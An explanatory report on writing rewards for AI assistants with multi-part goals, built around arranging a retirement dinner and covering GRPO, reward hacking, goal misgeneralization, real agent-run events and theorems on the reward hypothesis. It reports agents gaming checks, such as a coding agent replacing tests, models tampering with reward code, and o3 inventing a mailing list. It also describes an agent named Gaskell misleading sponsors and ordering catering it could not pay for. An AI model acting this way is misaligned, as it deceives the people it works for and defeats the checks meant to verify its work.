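# Specifying rewards for AI assistants with multi-part goals, such as arranging an event

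## Rewards, goals and the example of a dinner for forty

Reward specification is the task of writing a *reward function*, a rule that expresses what an artificial agent should achieve by assigning a number to what the agent does or brings about. Training then pushes the agent to increase that number. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many researchers never face this task because they work on standard benchmarks that come with a reward function. People who build systems for use in the world have to write their own, and their choice of reward can determine whether the project works at all.

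Rewards are easier to specify for games, because an Atari game keeps a score and a board game ends with a winner. Leike, Krueger and colleagues observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that ordering food and answering email have neither, and that the objective exists only in the intentions of the user, who understands it implicitly and may never have put it into words. Arranging an event is the same kind of task, but harder because the objective has several parts.

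This report uses a retirement dinner as its example throughout. A host asks an AI assistant to arrange the dinner for 40 guests on a budget of 2,000 pounds, or 50 pounds a head. One of the guests has a severe nut allergy.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard terms. The *agent* is a program that makes decisions. Each decision is an *action*, and everything the agent deals with is its *environment*. For the dinner, the actions are emails, phone calls, bookings and payments, and the environment includes the restaurants, the guests and the host's bank account. The agent usually observes only part of the environment; for instance, it can't see the kitchen.

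An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, formally a function that takes a situation and returns a probability for each available action. In an assistant built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to what it might write or do next, given the conversation and the results of earlier steps. Training changes those probabilities by changing the model's weights.

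One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*. For the dinner, the episode might begin with the host's request and end when somebody has paid the last bill. Along the way the agent may receive a *reward*, a number, after each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

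Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one. Many agent tasks use an *end-of-task reward*, a single number given only when the episode ends. With γ = 1, the return equals that number.

The *value function* gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. Suppose the assistant has booked a room and spent 1,200 pounds but has not yet found a caterer. If half the episodes that pass through this point end with a reward of 0.9 and the other half with 0.3, the value of the situation is 0.6. Unlike a reward, which the agent receives, a value is a forecast of future rewards that a person or a network has to estimate.

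Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which presupposes that the goal can be written as a reward. Even if it can, the problem of *credit assignment* remains, which is working out which of many actions earned or lost the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues stress that most real decision problems take a long time to finish and give late feedback, with little sign of what caused it. If the retirement dinner goes well, the cause may be the choice of restaurant three weeks earlier, or the guests may have been in a good mood.

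### How GRPO compares attempts

A common way to train language-model agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents.

The method works by comparison. The current model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and the reward function scores each complete attempt. The algorithm then works out an *advantage* for each one, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as the worth of an answer relative to its peers:

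advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the full formula, which also limits how much a single round can gain by shifting a probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

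Suppose four attempts at arranging the dinner score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the attempts are much worse and score 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages are the same. GRPO therefore reinforces the best attempt in a group even when every attempt is bad. If all four attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

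Earlier methods commonly trained a second network, a critic, to estimate the value function, and judged actions against its estimates. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes much less memory but is less precise. Every step of an attempt gets the score of the whole attempt, and *ProAS* (2026) criticizes this for treating all steps alike, whatever each one contributed. In the attempt that scored 0.8, a curt email to the florist gets the same credit as the choice of a good restaurant. This should partly average out over many groups, since curt emails will appear in bad attempts too, but that takes many attempts. Some variants try to distinguish between steps. *TAPO* (2026) describes one, GiGPO, that also looks for moments when different attempts reached the same situation, compares what the agent did next, and adds the result to the advantage of the whole attempt.

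GRPO needs several attempts from an identical start, but a real retirement dinner can't be repeated. Training with GRPO therefore requires a simulated host, restaurants and guests, and the agent learns what works on them, which may not work on real people.

### The goal, the written reward and the learned behaviour

The phrase "the agent's goal" can refer to what the host has in mind, the reward function someone has written, or how the trained agent behaves, and all three can differ.

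*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines a true reward function, r*, which assigns every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1 according to the designer's preferences. In practice r* is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, r̂. This idealisation is useful, but its assumption that a complete r* exists may not hold for the dinner, because a host may discover only on the night that the speeches mattered more than the room. Leike and colleagues rely on the weaker assumption that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. That seems right for dinners, since many people who could not organise one can tell whether it went well.

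When the written reward differs from what its author wanted, the agent can score well without achieving the author's goal. This is called *reward hacking* or specification gaming. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on how to write rewards for future AI systems, gives the example of a coding agent that earns points when its program passes a set of tests, and replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. Similarly, if the reward for attendance at the dinner counts the names on the acceptance list, the assistant can raise its reward by adding guests who never replied.

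The other gap is between the written reward and the learned behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. In a well-known toy case, an agent in a video game receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts that the agent learned to go to the end of the level, so it pursued the wrong goal once the coin was somewhere else.

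Something similar could happen with the allergic guest. Suppose the reward correctly checks for a safe dish, but every restaurant in the training dinners happens to have a nut-free standard menu. An agent could earn full reward in training by always ordering the standard menu, and then order it at a restaurant that puts almonds in everything. A better-worded reward would not prevent this, but more varied training dinners might. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinction. In reward hacking the specification is wrong, while in goal misgeneralization it leaves open several goals that fit the training data equally well. The two can also combine. The same document describes AI systems that learned small-scale gaming in training, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and occasionally went on to tamper with the code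 of their own reward function.

### Assistants that act, and two uses for a reward

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Leike and colleagues list as factors the complexity of the task, the number of ways the agent can affect the world, and the room for unacceptable outcomes. They note that an agent picking music can do less damage than one cleaning a room.

By that measure, assistants have progressed a lot in 2026. Paul (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, that in September Meta released an assistant that can send emails, sell a car and book travel on a person's behalf, despite concerns inside the company that it mismanages its access. In November, Google gave its Gemini assistant a mode for similar chores. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*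 (2026), Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service appointment and entered it in the user's calendar in under five minutes.

A host can check a draft menu before anyone acts on it, but when an assistant writes to forty people and pays a deposit, the host may not learn of a mistake until days later. Some safeguards do not depend on the reward. For example, Gemini's users can set a hard spending cap in advance. A cap of 2,000 pounds would prevent overspending but would not protect the guest with the allergy. To avoid most problems, the host has to rely on the behaviour that training produced.

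A reward can also serve purely as a measurement. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a fictional shop and a fictional airline, with a language model playing the customer. At the end of each conversation, the agent receives 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions, but would settle for whichever option saves more money. The agent must make the right return, change nothing else in the database, and state the two sums of money involved.

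Yao and colleagues used this reward to compare agents, not to train them. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trains its customer-service agents on one dataset and reserves a later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, for measuring how often they succeed.

A flawed reward could do more harm in training than in evaluation. Yao and colleagues concede that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success without being sufficient, since an agent could issue a refund without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. In an evaluation, that flaw makes some agents look better than they are. In training, an agent that skipped the confirmation would lose no reward, and if skipping saved steps or avoided errors, training would make it more common.

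τ-bench can use such a simple check because each task was written to have only one right answer. Each retail task was run more than 40 times to find ambiguities in the customers' instructions, which were rewritten until none remained. Rewriting could not give a dinner a single right answer, because many different evenings would please the host, and many more would please the host in only some respects.

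### Three plans for the dinner

For example, suppose the assistant could arrange any of three dinners. Each dinner gets a score from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) on each of four *concerns*, which are aspects of the goal that somebody can judge separately. The score for a single concern is a *component reward*.

| | Attendance | Food | Venue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
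| Plan B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Plan C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Plan A fills an excellent room at a good price but has no safe dish for the guest with the nut allergy. Plan B is decent in every respect but not outstanding in any. Plan C is a splendid evening but goes far over the 2,000-pound budget. Ranking the three plans would require an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns several component rewards into one number, and the table does not contain one.

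The entries already depend on choices about scoring, however. Plan A's 0.2 for food reflects a choice to treat the danger to one guest as close to a failure of the whole meal. Scoring by the share of guests with something safe to eat would give the same meal 39 out of 40, or 0.975. Plan C's 0.0 is the bottom of the scale, so a plan that cost twice as much would get the same score.

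## One score at the end: what it says about events that AI agents arranged

AI agents have arranged events with real guests, and three of these events are documented well enough to score. In each case, people gave the agents instructions and let them work. Nobody trained the agents on the result, so a score can only measure these events after the fact. We can still work out what training on that score would have reinforced.

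### A story in a park, June 2025

AI Village is a project of AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. Several language-model agents each have a computer with internet access, share a group chat that visitors can join, and work for weeks toward a common goal. In spring 2025 the goal was "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June, listened to an interactive science-fiction story and voted on how it should continue.

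OpenAI's model o3 led the search for a venue and assumed a budget that did not exist. In 26 days o3 sent one email to a venue, and two other agents sent seven between them. One negotiation reached a price of $7,500, which the agents did not have. After about 20 days the organisers told the agents to give up the search. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that was written by a language model and quotes the organisers' messages, reports that they told the agents to pick a public park, skip the permit and concentrate on getting people to come.

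Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents spent the next four days looking for the contacts, although several people told them that the list never existed. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) explains how an error like this can last. Each agent works from a memory file that it regularly condenses, and it tends to drop doubts about its conclusions when it does so. Other agents may then copy the invented fact into their own files and build on it. Kozobarich also describes AI Village as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment, so one event there is weak evidence about how agents usually perform.

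Other parts of the job went well. The agents wrote the story, made the slides and a sign-up form, advertised the evening, and found a reader through a request Sonnet posted on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with an organisation that studies AI welfare, answered it the day before the event. In *Primary Hope*, Schiavo describes getting the slides at 6:08 pm for a 7 pm start, along with a QR code that did not work. She brought her own satellite internet terminal because the park has poor phone reception. When one of the audience's choices led to a dead end in the story, the agents fixed the slides right away.

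The event got its food by accident. After the reading, the agents tried one delivery website after another to order cheese pizza without a credit card. Meanwhile, an unrelated running club picnicking nearby walked over and offered the group three cheese pizzas it couldn't finish.

### A meetup in Manchester, April 2026

The event's own page, OpenClaw Manchester (2026), advertised a free evening meetup on 1 April at a Motel One hotel for people interested in OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. According to the page, an OpenClaw agent named Gaskell organised the meetup "entirely". The programme had a keynote, three shorter talks, a live demonstration, a Q&A with Gaskell and a raffle. The page lists the hotel and two technology companies as sponsors.

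The Guardian reported that about 50 people came, and its reporter enjoyed the evening. It also reported that Gaskell had misled about two dozen potential sponsors and ordered £1,426.20 worth of catering that it could not pay for. The event's page, which is an advertisement, mentions neither problem. A guest could have heard all the talks and gone home without suspecting that anything was wrong.

"Entirely" also somewhat overstates Gaskell's role, because people gave the talks and the demonstration, and a hotel supplied the room. But finding speakers and a room is most of what an organiser does, and Gaskell seems to have done much more of it than the agents in San Francisco did a year earlier.

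### A showcase in San Francisco, June 2026

In June 2026 AI Village gave four newer agents the goal "Organize an event!". AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) describes what happened in a summary written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summary carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, but it quotes the agents' and organisers' messages at length, and these quotations are more reliable than its interpretation of them.

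This time AI Digest assigned a human organiser, Schiavo, to help the agents from the start. She offered two venues, and the agents chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, took the printing to a shop when her printer broke, and tested the projector, microphones and Wi-Fi in the room.

The agents planned the programme and produced the printed materials and web pages for the activities. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, caught an error in the venue's address before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, worked through the materials as an imaginary shy guest who would not ask for help. It found a sign with out-of-date times and an activity that would have left such a guest stuck. Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic suspended access to the model the night before under a US export control directive.

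More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was condensing its memory, and another agent, Kimi K2.6, went silent in the middle of a demonstration. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and another a blank white rectangle.

Free events often lose a large part of their sign-ups, whoever runs them. *OpenSearch Munich User Group meetup, 30 June 2026*, a post about an evening that people organised, reports 66 registrations and about 30 participants, a turnout of about 45%. At the showcase, turnout was 21% at most. One meetup is limited evidence, but it suggests that the turnout at The Fold was poor even for a free event.

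### Five scores for the same evenings

Here is how the three events do on five end-of-task rewards that a sensible person might choose.

| End-of-task reward | Dolores Park, 2025 | Manchester, 2026 | The Fold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event took place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attendance against target | 0.23 | about 50 came, target unknown | 15 came, target unknown |
| Guests' enjoyment | fairly good | good, from one reporter | mixed |
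| Host's rating | high | depends on what the host knew | high |
| All requirements met | 0 | 0 if the list includes honesty or payment | 1 or 0, depending on the list |

All three agents or teams of agents succeeded completely by the measure in the top row, and all failed by the strict list in the bottom row. The measures in between rank them in different orders.

Attendance is the easiest of these to count, but converting it to a score requires a denominator. The goal for Dolores Park specified 100 people and 23 came, which gives 0.23. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village* describes the 100 as the number the agents hoped to attract, and a host who saw it that way would be less disappointed with 23. Dividing by sign-ups instead would give the showcase about 0.21, while Dolores Park would get full marks because it had only eight sign-ups two days beforehand. Ranking the events by headcount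 alone would put Manchester first.

Nobody seems to have published ratings from the guests. Schiavo thought the story in the park "wasn't the best", though the audience chuckled at points, and one listener said they had flown in from Texas. At The Fold, a guest complained that the evening felt generic. Most of these people probably came because AI agents had arranged the event, and for them a blunder like the coat hanger was part of the entertainment. Guests at a retirement dinner would be less forgiving. Ratings also come only from people who attend, so the 55 or more who signed up for the showcase but didn't come would not affect its score.

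The hosts in San Francisco were pleased. AI Digest called the 2025 season exciting, and in 2026 an organiser told the agents "Great job with the event everyone". However, AI Digest runs the Village to find out what agents can do, so even an interesting failure is useful to it. In Manchester, a host's rating would depend on when the host gave it. The host might be delighted as the guests left, but probably not after hearing about the catering order and the sponsors. If an episode ends only when somebody has paid the last bill, as it does for the retirement dinner, the Manchester meetup was not over when the doors closed at nine o'clock.

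The verdict in the bottom row depends on who writes the list of requirements. The Dolores Park event fails because the goal itself required 100 people. The instruction for the showcase was only to organise an event, so the showcase passes if that is the only requirement, and fails if the list also requires most of the people who sign up to come.

Treating the three events as one GRPO group illustrates how training would use these scores, although the events were not attempts at the same task. If the reward is 1 for any event that takes place, all three scores are equal and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all three fail a strict list. If the reward is the headcount, the scores are 23, 50 and 15, and the advantages are about −0.4, +1.4 and −1.0. The update would make everything Gaskell did more probable, including the misleading messages to sponsors and the catering order.

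### Skill, help and luck

An end score measures the whole evening, but the agents produced only part of it. At Dolores Park, the organisers decided to stop looking for a venue and supplied someone to stream the event online. Schiavo supplied the voice and the internet connection, and the audience was mostly people she knew. The eight earlier sign-ups suggest that the agents' advertising brought in some of the 23, but there is no way to tell how many.

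Some of the help counts in the agents' favour. Sonnet found Schiavo by asking in public for a reader, and getting a capable person to do what you can't do yourself is a large part of arranging anything. In 2026, however, AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help the agents. An end score would not distinguish between these two kinds of help.

The help that the agents received also makes the two San Francisco events hard to compare. The 2026 agents were far stronger models, had a proper hall and an experienced organiser, and prepared more carefully, but their event drew fewer people than the 2025 event.

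Training can correct for some of this. If every attempt in a group gets the same human helper, the helper raises all the scores by a similar amount, and subtracting the group's average removes most of the effect. Luck that differs between attempts does not cancel. If a score had included whether the guests in the park got fed, the update would have made the agents' last actions before the pizza arrived more probable. Those actions were failed attempts to pay for a pizza without a card. The update would also have reinforced the four-day search for a mailing list that did not exist. This error would fade over thousands of simulated events, because a running club would rarely turn up at the right moment, but with one event, or ten, it could easily outweigh anything useful.

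### Why a model learns slowly from one late score

A rough calculation shows how many events it might take. Suppose that phoning restaurants instead of emailing them raises the final score of a dinner by 0.05 on average, and that luck moves the score of a single dinner up or down by about 0.2 (its standard deviation). To detect the difference with reasonable confidence, the gap between the two averages should be at least two standard errors. The number of dinners needed with each method is then

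n = 2 × (2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05)² = 128

It therefore takes 256 dinners to settle one small choice. Training tests all the choices together, so every dinner provides some evidence about each one, but each choice also adds noise to the evidence about the others.

The problem is worse when the end score is all or nothing. Suppose the host of the retirement dinner writes down ten requirements, such as a room on the right date, a bill of no more than 2,000 pounds, a safe dish for the guest with the nut allergy and at least 35 guests at the table. The reward is 1 if all ten hold and 0 otherwise. If the assistant meets each requirement half the time, and the requirements are independent of each other, then all ten hold with probability

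0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight attempts contains no success at all with probability (1 − 1/1,024)⁸, which is about 99%. GRPO learns nothing from those groups. For an even chance of a single success, the group would need about 710 attempts.

These numbers improve quickly as the assistant gets better at each requirement:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All ten hold | All eight attempts in a group fail |
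|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 80% | 11% | 40% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | under 0.1% |

An all-or-nothing reward can therefore work well for an assistant that is already competent. At 80% per requirement, about three groups in five contain at least one success to learn from. Getting from 50% to 80% is the hard part. If the assistant learned to meet one of the ten requirements every time and stayed at 50% on the rest, its chance of complete success would rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512, and more than 98% of groups would still contain no successes. An assistant could thus improve at food or cost with almost no change in its reward.

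When an attempt finally succeeds, it produces a strong but crude training signal. In a group with one success and seven failures, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. A failed attempt that met nine of ten requirements gets the same −0.4 as one that met none, so the update makes the actions that met those nine requirements less probable.

We can also measure this in bits, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. When only 1 in 1,024 events passes, it carries about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the answer is nearly always "fail". Ten separate verdicts, one for each requirement, would carry ten bits if each requirement were met half the time, independently of the others, which gives the same 1 in 1,024 pass rate.

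This result depends heavily on the assumption that the requirements are independent. In a real event, one good decision often helps with several requirements, and a bad one, such as inventing a budget, can spoil several. If the ten requirements always held or failed together, all ten would hold in half of the attempts instead of one in 1,024. Requirements can also conflict, as better food and a lower bill do, which makes complete success rarer than the formula predicts. The requirements for a dinner probably fall somewhere between independence and always holding or failing together, so complete success is more likely than in the top row of the table, though this does not remove the problem.

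According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents spent 33 days on the Dolores Park event. At that pace, 1,024 attempts in sequence would take more than 90 years. Simulated events can run much faster and in parallel, but the simulator has to accurately model everything the final score depends on, including how many of the people who sign up will come.

### The case for scoring only the end

In spite of all this there are good reasons to prefer an end score, and the three events illustrate several of them.

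A single score at the end lets agents choose their own method. Anyone writing rewards in advance for the event in San Francisco would probably have included one for booking a venue, because events normally need one. The agents would have scored zero on it, even though the evening worked well on the grass. A reward for each email to a venue would have been worse, because it would have rewarded the agents for continuing a search that the organisers had to stop. Whoever writes a reward for a step has to know that the step is needed, and capable agents are useful partly because they may find a way to do without it.

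An end score is also harder to satisfy with paperwork. Sonnet's empty file was named as an export of a 93-person mailing list, and it would have passed a simple check that the list existed. In 2026 the agents produced so many overlapping planning documents that Schiavo asked them to cut the duplication, and on the day of the event two agents each prepared the same one-page guide for her helpers. A reward for written plans would have encouraged this duplication. Extra documents would not raise a count of the people in the park, provided that somebody actually counts the people and does not read the number from a list that the agents can edit.

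An overall rating can also reflect what matters to the host. A guest may enjoy an evening because of how the parts fit together, and someone who was there can judge this without being able to explain it. At The Fold, the cake arrived with "field" misspelled, and the agents and guests turned the mistake into a joke. A checker with a list would have deducted a point for the spelling. If Leike and colleagues are right that people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, a host's overall rating makes use of that ability. But hosts can only rate what they know about, so the rating could miss how the Manchester agent treated sponsors.

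An end score can be graded instead of all or nothing. A host's rating out of ten or the share of invited guests who came would usually differ between attempts, so GRPO would have different scores to compare in most groups. The score could also give partial credit for the requirements met, and researchers have measured the effects of this on travel planning. A graded score removes the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, but it doesn't solve credit assignment.

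A single final score works better for evaluation than for training, because no assistant has to learn from it. A host choosing between two assistants wants to know which one arranges better dinners, and doesn't need to know which email filled the room. The host mainly needs enough dinners to average out the luck. By the same calculation as before, telling apart two assistants whose average scores differ by 0.2 would take about eight dinners each.

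## Whether one number can express a goal with many parts

Any end score for the retirement dinner has to put attendance, food, venue and cost on one scale. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is possible for every goal. His *reward hypothesis* is that we can understand every goal or purpose as the pursuit of the highest expected total reward, where each reward is a single number, or *scalar*. The idea is so widespread that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three.

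People arguing about the hypothesis often confuse three claims: that a suitable reward function exists, that a person can write it down, and that an agent will learn well from it. The theorems below are only about existence. A reward function for the dinner could exist even if no host could write it down, and an assistant might need impractically many dinners to learn from one that a host did write down.

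### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current situation and action. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, responds only to reward. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of situations and actions that Bob might go through. The paper proves that, for each of these forms, there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

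A small example shows why. Suppose the host wants one hot course and one cold course, and doesn't mind which is which. The assistant chooses a starter and then a dessert, and the reward for the dessert can't depend on the starter. Let h₁ and c₁ be the rewards for a hot and a cold starter, and h₂ and c₂ the rewards for a hot and a cold dessert. Both mixed menus should score higher than both unmixed ones. But

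(h₁ + c₂) + (c₁ + h₂) = (h₁ + h₂) + (c₁ + c₂)

so the two good menus have the same combined score as the two bad ones, and at least one good menu scores no higher than one of the bad ones. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure, and a simpler one in which an agent on a grid has to keep moving in one direction, whichever it likes.

Such tasks were not rare in the experiments reported in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*. Each experiment used 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. Hosts don't choose their goals at random, however, so we can't infer from these experiments how often a real goal would be impossible to express this way.

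In some finite environments, a reward can express every task. For example, if the assistant's only decision is between two restaurants, a reward can express any preference between them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates the theorem by informally restating it as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task.

The problem with the menu disappears if the situation includes the starter, because the reward for a cold dessert can then depend on whether the starter was hot. An end-of-task reward based on the whole menu also avoids the problem. The theorem therefore limits rewards assigned to each step in isolation, and does not settle whether a final score can express the host's goal.

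### Five conditions on the host's preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences between *histories*, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did. These preferences also cover gambles between histories, since a restaurant may cancel or a guest may fall ill. The paper proves that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

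*Completeness* requires the host to prefer one of any two dinners or to be indifferent between them. A host might have no view on whether Plan A, which neglects the guest with the allergy, is worse than Plan C, which ruins the budget. This differs from indifference because an indifferent host would choose Plan A if it became 10 pounds cheaper, but a host who couldn't compare the plans would probably still be unable to choose.

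*Transitivity* requires that a host who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A host who picks whichever restaurant is better on more concerns can violate it. Suppose three restaurants rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z for food; Y, Z, X for the room; and Z, X, Y for price. Then X beats Y on two of the three concerns, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

*Continuity* requires that if the host prefers Plan B to Plan C and Plan C to Plan A, there is a probability p at which the host is indifferent between Plan C and a gamble that gives Plan B with probability p and Plan A otherwise. We can also use p to assign Plan C a value. If we give Plan B the value 1 and Plan A the value 0, and the host is indifferent at p = 0.9, then Plan C has the value 0.9.

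*Independence* requires the host to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. A host who prefers Plan B to Plan C must also prefer "Plan B if the coin lands heads, pizza in the park if tails" to "Plan C if heads, pizza in the park if tails".

These four axioms are enough for an end-of-task reward. They guarantee that every history has a value and that the host always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a value of 0.9 means nothing on its own, but neither choice affects the advantages in GRPO.

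Splitting the value into rewards for single steps requires the fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that putting the same step before two possible continuations multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step. With γ = 1, hiring a photographer first would not change how much better one menu is than another. A host who judges an evening by its worst moment violates the axiom. After a disastrous speech, a dull dessert no longer matters but a fire still does, so no single factor fits both.

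*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) discusses objectives that score a series of rewards as a whole, including by its highest, lowest or average reward. Even in a toy environment, switching between the sum, the mean and the maximum of the same rewards changes which policy is best. An agent can still compute many of these objectives one reward at a time, for example by remembering the lowest reward so far.

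### A host who will not trade safety for anything

Suppose the host will accept no extra risk to the guest with the nut allergy, whatever the benefit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalises this preference as "safety first", meaning that a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe alternative.

This preference violates continuity. Suppose the host can choose between an ordinary safe dinner and a splendid dinner that carries a probability p of an allergic reaction. The host prefers the ordinary dinner whenever p is above zero and the splendid one when p is zero, so no value of p makes the host indifferent between them. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that such a preference requires two numbers. The agent first compares the probability that nobody comes to harm, and compares the expected quality of a safe dinner only if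 those probabilities are equal.

A large penalty only approximates an absolute rule against causing an allergic reaction. If the quality of a dinner runs from 0 to 1 and a reaction scores −1,000, an assistant that maximises the expected score would accept a 0.02% risk of a reaction to raise the quality from 0.6 to 0.9. A penalty of a million would lower the risk it accepts, but not to zero.

However, few hosts would want the strict version if they thought it through. Every kitchen carries some risk, so the assistant would have to spend the whole budget if that cut the risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Not inviting the guest would reduce the risk even further. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

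For a finite list of plans, we can calculate how large the penalty must be. If the risks of any two plans are either equal or at least 1 in 10,000 apart, any penalty above 10,000 puts plans with different risks in the same order as the strict host would. Most hosts probably want something simpler, such as a kitchen that follows a recognised procedure for allergies, and a single score can include a check for that.

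### A coin toss between two guests

Now suppose that two guests want different restaurants, one Indian and one Italian, and the host cares about both guests equally. The host is indifferent between the restaurants but would rather toss a coin than simply choose, because a toss gives each guest the same chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar case in 1967. It violates independence. If each restaurant has a value of 0.7, the toss has an expected value of

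0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7

and can't be better than choosing one of them outright.

A common reply is to treat the toss as part of the outcome. This fits Bowling and colleagues' framework, because their histories include what the agent did. "Indian after a fair toss" could have a value of 0.75 and "Indian because the assistant chose it" a value of 0.7. This is a theoretical weakness, since anyone who can redescribe outcomes freely can defend independence against any counterexample, but it hardly matters to someone who just needs a reward that works. The practical difficulty is verifying the toss, because an assistant that chose the Indian restaurant and then invented a toss would also get 0.75.

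A host may also care about fairness across many dinners. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that it matters whether we combine the objectives before or after averaging. Suppose the guest who gets their choice has a satisfaction of 1, the other has 0, and the host cares about whichever is lower. The lower figure is 0 at every dinner, so its average is 0 even if a fair coin toss decides who gets their choice. If we average each guest's satisfaction first, the fair toss gives both guests 0.5, so the lower figure is 0.5. An agent that receives one combined number per dinner can only maximise the average of each dinner's lower figure. GRPO normally has this limitation, since it scores each attempt separately and no single score can show that the assistant favoured the same guest every time.

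Limits on averages violate independence as well. Suppose a company arranges many dinners and requires the expected bill to be no more than 2,000 pounds. An ordinary dinner at 2,000 pounds is then better than a superb one at 2,200. Now let a coin toss decide between each of these dinners and a cheap one at 1,600. The expected bills are 1,800 and 1,900 pounds, both within the limit, so the gamble that includes the superb dinner is better. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that problems with such constraints do not always fit the reward hypothesis. Shakerinava and colleagues note that the best policy may even need to be random. The company might do best, for example, by choosing at random between restaurants that cost 2,200 and 1,800 pounds. The host of the retirement dinner has a limit on a single bill, which doesn't raise this problem.

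### Confirming the venue before inviting the guests

Hosts also care about the order of events. An assistant should confirm the restaurant before it sends the invitations, but adding the rewards for these two steps gives the same total in either order. Discounting could break the tie by making confirmation worth more the sooner it happens, but it would also reward haste in general, including confirming a restaurant before asking about nut allergies.

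A better solution is to record whether the restaurant has confirmed and let the reward depend on that record. A *reward machine* does this systematically. It has a small number of states, moves between them when certain events occur, and sets the reward according to its current state. Here the machine would start in "unconfirmed", where it would penalise invitations, and move to "confirmed", where it would not, when the restaurant accepts. The reward is then Markov again, as long as the situation includes the machine's state.

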